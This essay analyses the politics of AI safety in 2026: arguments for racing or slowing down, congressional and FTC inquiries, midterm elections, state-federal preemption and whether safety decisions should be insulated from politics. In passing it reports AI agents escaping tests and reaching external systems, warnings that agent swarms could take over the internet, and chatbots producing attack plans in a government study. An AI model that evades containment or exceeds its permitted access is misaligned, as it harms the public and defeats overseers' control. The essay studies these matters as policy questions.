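Even the first half depends on the scores. If a racing developer risks a disaster that it would have to pay for, and the expected cost is 1.5, racing alone is worth only 2.5 and racing together 0.5. Slowing down then scores higher whatever the rival does. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made much the same point against the companies on 13 September. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone else's permission to slow down (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

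OpenAI's pauses earlier that summer support his view. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on 29 September. But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a two-year pause, which no leading developer has tried.

People use both being behind and being ahead of other countries as reasons to race on AI. Those who fear falling behind say that their country cannot risk slowing down, but Trump gave his country's lead as the reason for not cooperating with China: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" If both positions justify racing, the rival's position doesn't really decide the matter. Trump's government had agreed with China a week before he said this to set up a channel for AI incidents, so some cooperation was clearly possible.

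Wang (2024) argued in *Contesting AI Safety* that rising tension with China may add to the risk of catastrophe as much as American leadership reduces it. Someone who cares about safety therefore has to weigh the two, but the image of an arms race hides this trade-off by suggesting that winning is itself the safe course.

### "The danger is too great for ordinary politics"

Few people say outright that experts should take over because the danger is so great. Critics mostly infer this view from talk about speed and scale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The comparison does suggest that democracy is too slow for AI, but it supports faster institutions better than rule by experts, because the hobbits in the story want to rouse Treebeard, not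 replace him.

Müller and Spielkamp trace the appeal to scale to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If 10 trillion people might live in the future, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 million lives on average, so it counts for more than saving a million people today. Nobody can measure so small a probability for an event that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the calculation gives no proper weight to rights and dignity, even though it looks neutral.

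This is a fair objection to one school of thought. It has less force against people who think a disaster is close, because they don't need trillions of future people to justify their concern. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. That claim can be judged on the evidence, without deciding how much weight to give future people.

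In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue more broadly that alarm about AI makes social conflicts look like technical problems that better design could solve, and gives industry insiders more authority than the public. As a result, they say, decisions about infrastructure, energy and working conditions become matters of engineering. They explain that in a typical moral panic, the authorities exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. In the panic over AI, the people raising the alarm run the companies that sell the product, and by warning that it could destroy civilization, they also advertise its power.

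Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure whether alarm drew attention away from these subjects. Some facts in their introduction are hard to reconcile with it. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction, and opposition to data centres became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. These disputes about infrastructure and energy grew while the warnings were loudest. The argument may hold better for working conditions, where the paper offers less evidence either way.

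Luccioni and LaCroix also object that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's failure to secure its systems look like a quirk of the technology. The language does carry that risk, but the European Commission still opened its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

The clearest case of an emergency pushing a decision towards the experts comes from elected politicians. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI called on the leading developers to work together on the pace of development. They described such coordinated efforts as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". The lawmakers had just shown that legislatures can bind these companies, but they asked the companies to settle the pace among themselves.

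### Whose choice is a slowdown?

People who call for a slowdown have a good answer to the charge of depoliticization, because they wouldn't ask for a change of pace unless they believed the pace could change. In Hay's terms, they are trying to move the subject out of the realm of necessity, where "AI is coming fast" is treated as a fact that everyone must adapt to.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask for a slowdown. According to the letter, then, nobody can yet choose the pace of progress, but that could become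 possible.

The signatories wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time, but they did not say which of these should then choose. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, was more definite. He said that democratic processes should set the pace, not individual companies, and that the public first needs information about what the companies are doing. The blogger Zvi reproduces his comment in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, along with a count of signatures from the first evening, which came to about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many prominent researchers signed the letter, but these shares are too small to treat it as the view of the industry's workforce.

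Nate Soares, who heads an organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, objected that the signatories' phrase "To realize AI's potential" assumes development will go ahead and merely needs more care. Critics fault AI enthusiasts for the same assumption. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Zvi thought Soares was too harsh, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. But Soares is right that the wording opens only the pace of development to debate, and not whether to build at all.

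Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and called for an actual slowdown. He proposed common standards among companies in democratic countries and verifiable agreements with China. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. He also asked the government for a limited exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to limit production.

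| Who, in 2026 | What they wanted | Who would set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies, July | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Not stated |
| State legislators, September | Joint action by developers | The developers |
| Amodei, September | A coordinated slowdown | The companies at first, then governments too |
| Sacks, September | Whatever each company thinks responsible | Each company |
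| Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, September | A full pause on self-improving AI | Presumably Congress |

The exemption matters most for who decides, because a government that grants it lets companies agree on a pace without setting one itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together worth nearly $6 trillion, were already discussing an industry body to write safety standards. An agreement on pace could make everyone safer, but unless the government attached conditions and published the terms, it could also let three companies decide how quickly the rest of the world gets new medicines or loses jobs. Amodei's essay does ask governments to take part, but companies control the steps that could begin soonest.

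### How the language supports the other instruments

Persuasion can support the other tactics that Flinders and Buller describe. Voters who believed that global markets would punish any lax government were more likely to see an independent Bank of England or a fixed borrowing rule as common sense. Persuasion made the institution and the rule look less like choices, though it settled no policy by itself.

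OpenAI and Anthropic also invoke rivalry in their scaling policies, where a competitor's conduct may excuse weaker safeguards or a decision to proceed. Rivalry also supports keeping those policies voluntary, because if the government must not slow the companies down, self-policing is the main option left. On the day he promised never to stifle AI, Trump signed the White House accord and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

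Talk of catastrophe tends to support binding instruments instead. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that it can justify licensing and compute thresholds, which may protect the largest companies from smaller and open-source competitors. This concern doesn't fit existing American laws well, because California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. It would apply more to a licence that every developer needed.

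The parallel with monetary policy therefore fails in an important respect. New Labour's talk of globalization supported one course of policy, and the main opposition party largely agreed with it. In AI policy, one group says the country cannot slow down and another says it must. Because the two claims conflict, it is harder to present either as a fact of nature rather than an opinion.

### What would show that debate had narrowed

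Events in September 2026 count against the second premise, at least for the pace of AI in the United States, because politicians were still proposing a wide range of options. Within days of Amodei's essay, Khanna called for a full pause, the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries demanded immediate action, and the Republican Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed rules could help China but wanted a meeting to agree on safeguards.

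A few weeks of heavy coverage don't settle the question for other subjects or countries. A researcher could list the policy options that legislators and newspapers mentioned before and after inevitability became a common theme, and check whether the list got shorter. That comparison would be hard to interpret because AI got much more public attention after ChatGPT's release, and a longer list might reflect only that attention. Comparing countries whose leaders talk about AI differently might work better. To test Luccioni and LaCroix's claim, a researcher could check whether coverage of jobs and energy falls when coverage of catastrophe rises.

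Experiments can isolate the effect of such talk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against the idea that alarm crowds out other concerns. But the experiments measured worry after a few headlines, not which policies people thought were possible after years of hearing that AI is unstoppable. A better test of claims of inevitability would show some participants a statement that nobody can slow AI down, then ask everyone to name things their government could do about AI.

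Legislative records may offer the most direct evidence. When a sponsor withdraws a bill or weakens an amendment, the stated reason often appears in a committee report or a speech. If sponsors repeatedly gave up proposals because "China would win", and independent analysis showed that the proposals would have reduced any lead only slightly, all three premises would be true in those cases.

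## What brings a settled AI safety decision back into political dispute?

A settled decision usually comes back into dispute when a rule visibly fails, when delegation exposes a choice that few people had noticed, or when the people affected reject the official account. In 2026, the trigger for AI was a series of summer incidents in which companies' AI agents reached external systems. Legislators, regulators and voters began to question decisions that developers had made alone, but by December very few of them had gained any power to change those decisions.

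### How decisions come back

A rule's failure can reopen a settled decision to political dispute, as happened when Britain left the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992. The rule failed in a single day, so ministers could not explain the failure away. Monetary targets and compute thresholds fail more slowly, so politicians can revise them with less embarrassment.

Delegating a decision can attract attention that politicians hoped to avoid. Until 1999, British doctors and local health bodies quietly rationed expensive treatments. The government then created NICE, an agency that decides which treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. Wood (2015) explains in *Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis* that this turned an implicit local practice into an explicit national task that people could argue about openly.

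Wolf and Van Dooren (2018), in *Conflict reconsidered*, used 739 media articles and 32 interviews to study the long dispute in Antwerp over the Oosterweel connection, a multibillion-euro motorway project. They found that officials' attempts to end public debate had a "boomerang effect". The conflict disappeared for a time but then returned, and suppressing it could make it worse. The attempts also wasted the energy and ideas of people who wanted to take part. We can't infer from one famous dispute how often this happens, since a road that officials pushed through quietly would probably not have attracted such a study.

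### The Herceptin campaign

NICE faced a severe test in 2005 over Herceptin, a drug for an aggressive form of breast cancer. Its maker, Roche, announced trial results suggesting that early treatment could halve the chance of the cancer returning. European regulators had not yet licensed the drug for early use, so NICE could not begin its appraisal. Each local health trust decided whether to pay for the drug, so a woman's treatment could depend on where she lived. Ministers had created NICE largely to end this "post-code lottery".

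Patients formed a group called Women Fighting for Herceptin, which had help from a public relations firm and took a petition with 34,000 signatures to Downing Street. National newspapers ran 87 pieces about the drug in October alone. Several women took or threatened legal action against their trusts, and one, Ann Marie Rogers, won in the Court of Appeal in April 2006.

Patricia Hewitt, the Health Secretary, said trusts should not refuse Herceptin solely because of its cost, and Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, suggested that they allow it. In early November NICE announced a faster procedure that could run alongside licensing, and Herceptin was the first drug to go through it.

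To find out whether ministers had leaned on NICE, as this suggests, Wood interviewed 16 people involved and used a freedom of information request to obtain the emails between NICE and the Department of Health that mentioned Herceptin. There were only 25 in 16 months. Eight date from October and November 2005, when the pressure was greatest, and all eight were about handling the press. Wood acknowledges that emails don't record phone calls or meetings. A couple of interviewees thought the department might have phoned NICE once about the drug, and that NICE had flatly rebuffed it.

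Wood attributes NICE's resistance to "institutional double glazing", a combination of formal separation from ministers and a habit of deferring to medical expertise. The department appointed NICE's chair, but NICE appointed the outside committee that judged the evidence, which put the decision two steps from ministers. Once the appraisal began, the department was only one of several bodies that could comment, and NICE published the comments. Deference came more easily because NICE's leaders had been in their posts for years and had a good reputation, and officials doubted that ministers knew enough to second-guess them.

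The Herceptin case is less conclusive than it may appear. NICE recommended the drug in August 2006, as the campaigners had wanted, so nobody knows whether a refusal would have withstood the campaign. NICE kept control of the recommendation, but the campaign changed several related decisions, including how soon the appraisal began and whether some patients got the drug in the meantime.

AI safety institutes have much less protection from political intervention. A British minister changed his institute's remit in a speech, and no separate committee stands between the minister and the testers. Evaluators also find it harder to earn deference when they say their own measurements are unreliable. Wood observes that ministers often face calls to intervene after a food safety scare but rarely over monetary policy, even after the financial crisis that began in 2007. AI safety now looks more like food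 safety in attracting such calls.

### Inquiries into the summer's incidents

In September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, began investigating OpenAI's decision to continue a test after detecting misbehaving agents. He called the decision reckless and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over its records, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The inquiry brought into public view a decision that OpenAI had made without outside approval.

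In *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Mother Jones doubted that OpenAI would comply. House members had asked for its incident logs by 24 August, but it provided only some of them, a week late. OpenAI had let two research organizations investigate, but Representative Greg Casar objected that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was not public release. The magazine concluded that the Senate inquiry was closer to a mild concession to public opposition than a step towards regulation.

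The inquiry coincided with bolder proposals. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, with Casar in the House, planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. But Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December.

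The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more immediate power. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also wanted marketing materials and reportedly planned to question top executives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws at about the same time.

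Consumer law mainly lets the FTC ask whether a company misled or unfairly harmed its customers. These powers can reopen the question of whether a developer's safeguards matched its promises, but they are poorly suited to deciding how much catastrophic risk the developer may accept. The FTC's chairman also sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force, so the FTC's investigation is not wholly separate from White House policy.

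In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights challenged the government's choice to rely on existing regulators and voluntary testing, and called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers can reject a committee's advice, and the AI minister's promise a few weeks later to legislate where necessary created no new powers. In October, New York's City Council held a hearing on AI risk, with witnesses from AI companies and former employees. The hearing gave the critics a public platform, but the state legislature writes New York's rules for frontier developers.

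American legislators will be better able to demand answers after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and gain the power to subpoena witnesses. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) links the hearing to a study she had requested from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which got four leading chatbots to produce attack plans.

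Political attention to AI does not always extend to developers' safety decisions. Many of the plans collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Nvidia's chip exports or government surveillance. Members of Congress also disagree about who should lead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

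### What the polls measure

Most American adults want more control over AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. CBS News reported these figures in October without the sample size. The figures also don't show what people would give up for slower development, such as cheaper services or a lead over China.

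Voters seem less divided by party than their leaders are. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and Republicans and Democrats gave that answer in almost equal proportions. The survey came a year before the agents' escapes, so the escapes cannot explain the agreement.

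In an exit poll on election day in November 2026, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use could give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. The result therefore cannot show how many people were voting about safety.

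### The November 2026 elections

Data centres probably mattered more in the 2026 midterm campaign than developers' decisions about risk. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio defeated Republican incumbents partly by appealing to unease about these facilities. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also identifies opposition to data centres as a force in key races. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but many other issues were at stake, so AI should not get credit for the whole victory.

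Two funding networks fought over regulation more directly. Public First, which Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund, wants stricter rules and spent over $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still uncalled.

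Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. Crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them. Her figures cover both industries, so they do not isolate the effect of AI money.

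The most significant contests for AI safety involved legislators who wrote state laws. Scott Wiener of California, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won seats in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, had lost his Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million to support him. His defeat mobilized safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The attempt to make an example of Bores seems to have brought more attention to his cause, much as in Antwerp.

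Winning elections doesn't guarantee a law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, the bill would still need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Voters in forty-three cities voted to restrict data centre development, and those votes could affect what companies build there. No comparable ballot lets voters decide whether a developer should continue a dangerous training run.

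### Washington against the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state laws. Since 2025 the AI industry and the White House have repeatedly tried to use this principle against state AI laws, and each attempt would have changed who decides developers' duties.

| Date | Proposal or action | Who would decide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
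| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Congress, or developers if it did nothing | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states | Judges, at the government's request | In force |
| July 2026 | FTC statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | The FTC and judges | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress, with states excluded from three subjects | A sponsor is rewriting it |
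| November 2026 | The planned rewrite | Congress sets a minimum; states may exceed it | Outline only |

The budget bill would have done the most to close the question. It would have taken away a procedure states were using without setting a federal safety standard, returning the choice to developers until Congress acted. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans looked for another way to pass a similar measure that November. Trump then turned to an executive order, which also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

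Pressure can change a state law even if no judge strikes it down. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original Act.

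Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act to cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would also bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have been legislating on the same subjects.

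This would move the choice from state legislatures to Congress, though a three-year limit on the ban would eventually let states regulate again. The limit did not reassure Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If a dangerous model appears in the first year, restoring the states' power in the fourth would do little to address it.

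Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one set of national rules and that conflicting laws cost small firms the most. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI use spreads faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

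On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones in force. Lau and colleagues note that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under her version, people could take their objections to Congress or a state legislature, but someone, probably a judge, would have to decide which of two different laws protects people better.

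Supporters of state authority do not all want the same thing. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, and to let the federal government oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would divide responsibility similarly. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so under this division the states could keep their general authority but lose some of their most important AI safety laws.

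For now, deadlock in Congress favours the states. An ordinary bill to override their AI laws would need the same 60 Senate votes as a bill to regulate developers, so opponents of either can block it. The proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws was put in a budget bill partly because such bills can pass with a simple majority, but only one senator voted to keep it.

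## Should some AI safety decisions be kept out of day-to-day politics?

There is a good case for keeping politicians out of decisions about whether a particular AI model meets a safety standard, but a much weaker one for letting experts or companies choose the standard. Most arguments for protecting a decision from day-to-day political pressure depend on the goal already being settled, and nobody has settled the goal for AI safety.

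### A promise worth breaking

The best-known argument for insulation concerns promises that a sensible government would later want to break. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had committed to a rule in advance. In one of the paper's examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once houses are there, the government will build dams to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses.

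A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that any model with dangerous hacking skills must wait a year before release, unless its developer has built strong safeguards in advance. In this invented example, releasing the model on time is worth 100 to society, and releasing it a year late is worth 60. The safeguards cost 10 and reduce the expected harm from 40 to 10.

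| What happens | Benefit | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer builds safeguards early, so no pause is necessary | 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| The developer builds none, and the government waives the pause | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| The developer builds none, and the government enforces the pause while the developer adds them | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If the developer hasn't built safeguards, the government does better by waiving the pause (60 rather than 40). The developer can predict this, so it doesn't spend money on them, and society gets 60 instead of 80. If the developer had been sure the government would enforce the pause, it would have built the safeguards to avoid the delay, and no pause would have been needed.

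Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and whether it arises depends on the size of the harm. If the expected harm without safeguards were 70, waiving the pause would be worth only 30, and the government would want to enforce the pause anyway. The argument therefore applies best to moderate risks. Someone who expects a catastrophe needs a further premise, such as that politicians will underestimate the danger or ignore anything that happens after the next election.

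Central banking became the most famous application. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment u depends on the gap between the inflation people expect, xᵉ, and actual inflation, x:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u* is the economy's natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. Once people expect that inflation, unemployment returns to u* but the inflation remains. The two economists won the 2004 Nobel Prize partly for this idea, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*.

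Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough for everyone to notice a breach and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that new rules passed by Congress take effect only after two years. That is a long time in AI, where developers might by then need only an eighth as much compute to match a given model. The emergency exception could also end up covering most changes, because people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it both say the situation is urgent.

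Their model assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it is that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Because the model assumes agreement, it can't show who should choose the goal when people want different things.

### Why an independent agency might help

A legislature cannot bind its successors, so people may not believe a promise written into ordinary law. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, regards this as the main reason governments now delegate to independent agencies. He doubts the older explanation that politicians lack expertise, because they write very detailed tax laws.

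Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states set up commissions to regulate public utilities, which cities had regulated until then. According to some historians whom Majone cites, utilities had been reluctant to invest because a city could impose onerous rules once the money was spent. AI safeguards are a similar investment, because a developer that spends heavily on them loses out if the government later lets careless rivals go ahead.

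Credibility also matters abroad. China would have more reason to accept a joint slowdown if the next American president couldn't cancel the American half with a signature, as Trump cancelled Biden's compute threshold.

Majone thinks delegation has a serious drawback, because politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. The agency has to earn its own, partly by giving reasons that courts and the public can examine. When its decisions have large effects outside its field, such as job losses from an environmental measure, he would leave the conflict to elected politicians. Overriding an agency should therefore be neither too easy nor too hard. In Germany, the economics minister can allow a merger that the competition authority has forbidden, but must first obtain the opinion of a separate commission. The intervention is public, and ministers rarely use this power.

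Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked why Congress delegates decisions about interest rates but writes tax law itself. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he suggests three considerations: how much a decision depends on expertise rather than values, how far ahead it requires people to look, and whether it affects everyone similarly or favours particular groups.

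Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen clearly requires expertise. AI safety rules also require patience, because they impose costs immediately and prevent harms that may be years away. Leicht (2024) observes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this makes them unpopular. Blinder's third consideration gives no clear answer. Restrictions on advanced models fall mainly on a few companies, which lobby hard against them. Blinder calls such cases a "genuine dilemma" because they are where interest groups do the most damage, but choosing winners and losers is also a value judgement that belongs to politicians.

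### Can depoliticization serve democracy?

Majone and Blinder think democracy can tolerate delegation under the right conditions, while the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks democracy requires it. His *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) begins with electoral boundaries. Politicians who draw their own districts have a personal stake in the result, so many countries give the job to commissions and leave parliament with only ultimate control.

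He adds three ways in which seeking votes can defeat the common good. A politician can use one horrific crime to discredit a sentencing policy that works well overall. Moral disapproval of prostitution can stop voters from comparing regulation with a ban. And a small group that stands to lose a lot will organize better than a large group whose members each stand to gain a little. AI safety resembles this last case, since there are only a few developers, while the public's interest in avoiding disaster is diffuse.

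Whether Pettit's remedies are democratic depends on what democracy is for. He accepts that if it exists to carry out the people's collective will, giving power to appointed officials makes a country less democratic. He prefers to see democracy as a way to make government follow reasons that people on all sides accept as relevant. Elections help to find policies that those reasons support. But a majority or a well-connected elite can still push through policies that serve only itself, so citizens also need ways to challenge decisions. Pettit compares voters to newspaper editors, who don't write the articles but can reject or amend them.

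This defence sets a demanding standard for AI because Pettit requires that citizens be able to contest decisions through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and public consultation. His argument can't justify the NSA's classified standard for advanced models, since outsiders can't contest what they can't see. For a similar reason, it can't justify a company setting its own risk thresholds without consulting anyone.

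### The limits of the central-bank analogy

| | Interest rates | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed target? | Mostly; politicians set a target for inflation, or broad goals such as stable prices and employment | No; laws list harms to manage but rarely say how much risk is acceptable |
| Can outsiders measure the outcome? | Yes; official figures for inflation appear every month | Only in part; they can count incidents but not the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened |
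| Can anyone dismiss the people who decide? | Yes, though usually only for good cause | Governments can dismiss the heads of their institutes, but not the company executives who release models |

Politicians face a similar temptation in AI safety and monetary policy, because a popular AI product and cheap credit before an election both bring benefits now and problems later. Both subjects also involve forecasts that most legislators can't check.

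AI safety differs from monetary policy most in how hard its results are to measure. Suppose one safety regime leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves a 0.1 per cent chance. The first has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years (0.99^10), and the second has a 99 per cent chance. Voters could therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which regime they had, although one is ten times as dangerous. By contrast, people can usually tell within a year or two if a central bank is missing its inflation target.

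An AI agency could instead be accountable for near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, because these happen often enough to count. That would be an improvement if developers had to report them. But an agency that looked only at near misses could overlook dangers that arise without warning.

Some mistakes with AI, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, can't be reversed. This strengthens the argument for binding rules made in advance, but it also makes it more dangerous to give the wrong body the final say.

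### Keeping AI safety away from the parties

Some people who work on AI safety want to avoid politics for a more practical reason. They fear that if opposition to safety measures becomes part of one American party's identity, that party will block any serious law. They borrow a theory from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). According to their theory, a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups controls an issue for long periods and makes small adjustments. Then a crisis or a new way of describing the issue brings in the parties and the public, and policy can change suddenly.

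Advocates of this strategy point to gun control, which was largely a matter of crime prevention before activists took over the National Rifle Association at its 1977 convention. For AI, they recommend presenting safety as a technical problem and a shared moral concern, getting experts to agree on standards early, and seeming neither allied with nor opposed to people who work on bias and other questions of AI ethics.

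Leicht drew a related lesson from California's failed SB 1047. He argued that safety advocates had demanded binding laws before the dangers were tangible, and so created a well-organized opposition. In his view, safety institutes had attracted much less hostility and could build credibility for later. He advised that people "choose the moment to politicize the issue carefully" rather than avoid politics for ever.

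Events since December 2024 support only part of Leicht's argument. The British institute has grown, but the White House has taken over much of the American one, which Leicht had recognized as vulnerable. California passed a weaker law only a year after the defeat that worried him. The public fights over AI in 2026 haven't yet divided Democratic and Republican voters neatly.

The theory is less reassuring than its users suggest. One of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples is American nuclear power, which a closed group of officials, legislators and companies controlled and promoted in the 1950s. Safety concerns gained influence only after critics took them to the courts, the regulators and the public. If AI policy returned to a small circle, it would include developers but might not include safety campaigners.

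Calling a value judgement technical to keep political parties out of it is also deliberate discursive depoliticization. It may work for a time, but people who later discover the judgement have good reason to distrust whoever hid it. Advocates can avoid this by seeking allies in both parties while admitting that safety involves trade-offs.

### Objections from democratic theory

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict over values is permanent and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to do so. In *On the Political* (2005), she warned that when the main parties stop offering real alternatives, people express their anger in other ways, including by supporting the far right. On this view, people who lose work to AI and have no say in the important decisions might reject the safety bodies as well as the AI companies.

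Her prediction can be tested. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, treats the claim that unelected bodies strengthen populists as an empirical question, and argues that such bodies differ too much for one answer to cover them all. A defender of insulation can also accept that conflict is permanent. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* argues that good deliberation should make conflicts clearer, which people can then settle by negotiation or a vote. The political theorist Stuart White (2014) suggests that republican theories, a family that includes Pettit's, may be able to balance deliberation with open struggle.

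The French philosopher Jacques Rancière's work raises a harder problem for expert panels on AI risk, which settle in advance who is qualified to speak. He calls the ordinary arrangement that determines whose voice counts "the police", and reserves "politics" for moments when people without a recognized place demand to be heard as equals. One reply is that developers used to listen to nobody, so a public agency that must answer complaints is an improvement. I think this reply is right about how things were, but officials would still decide who gets heard.

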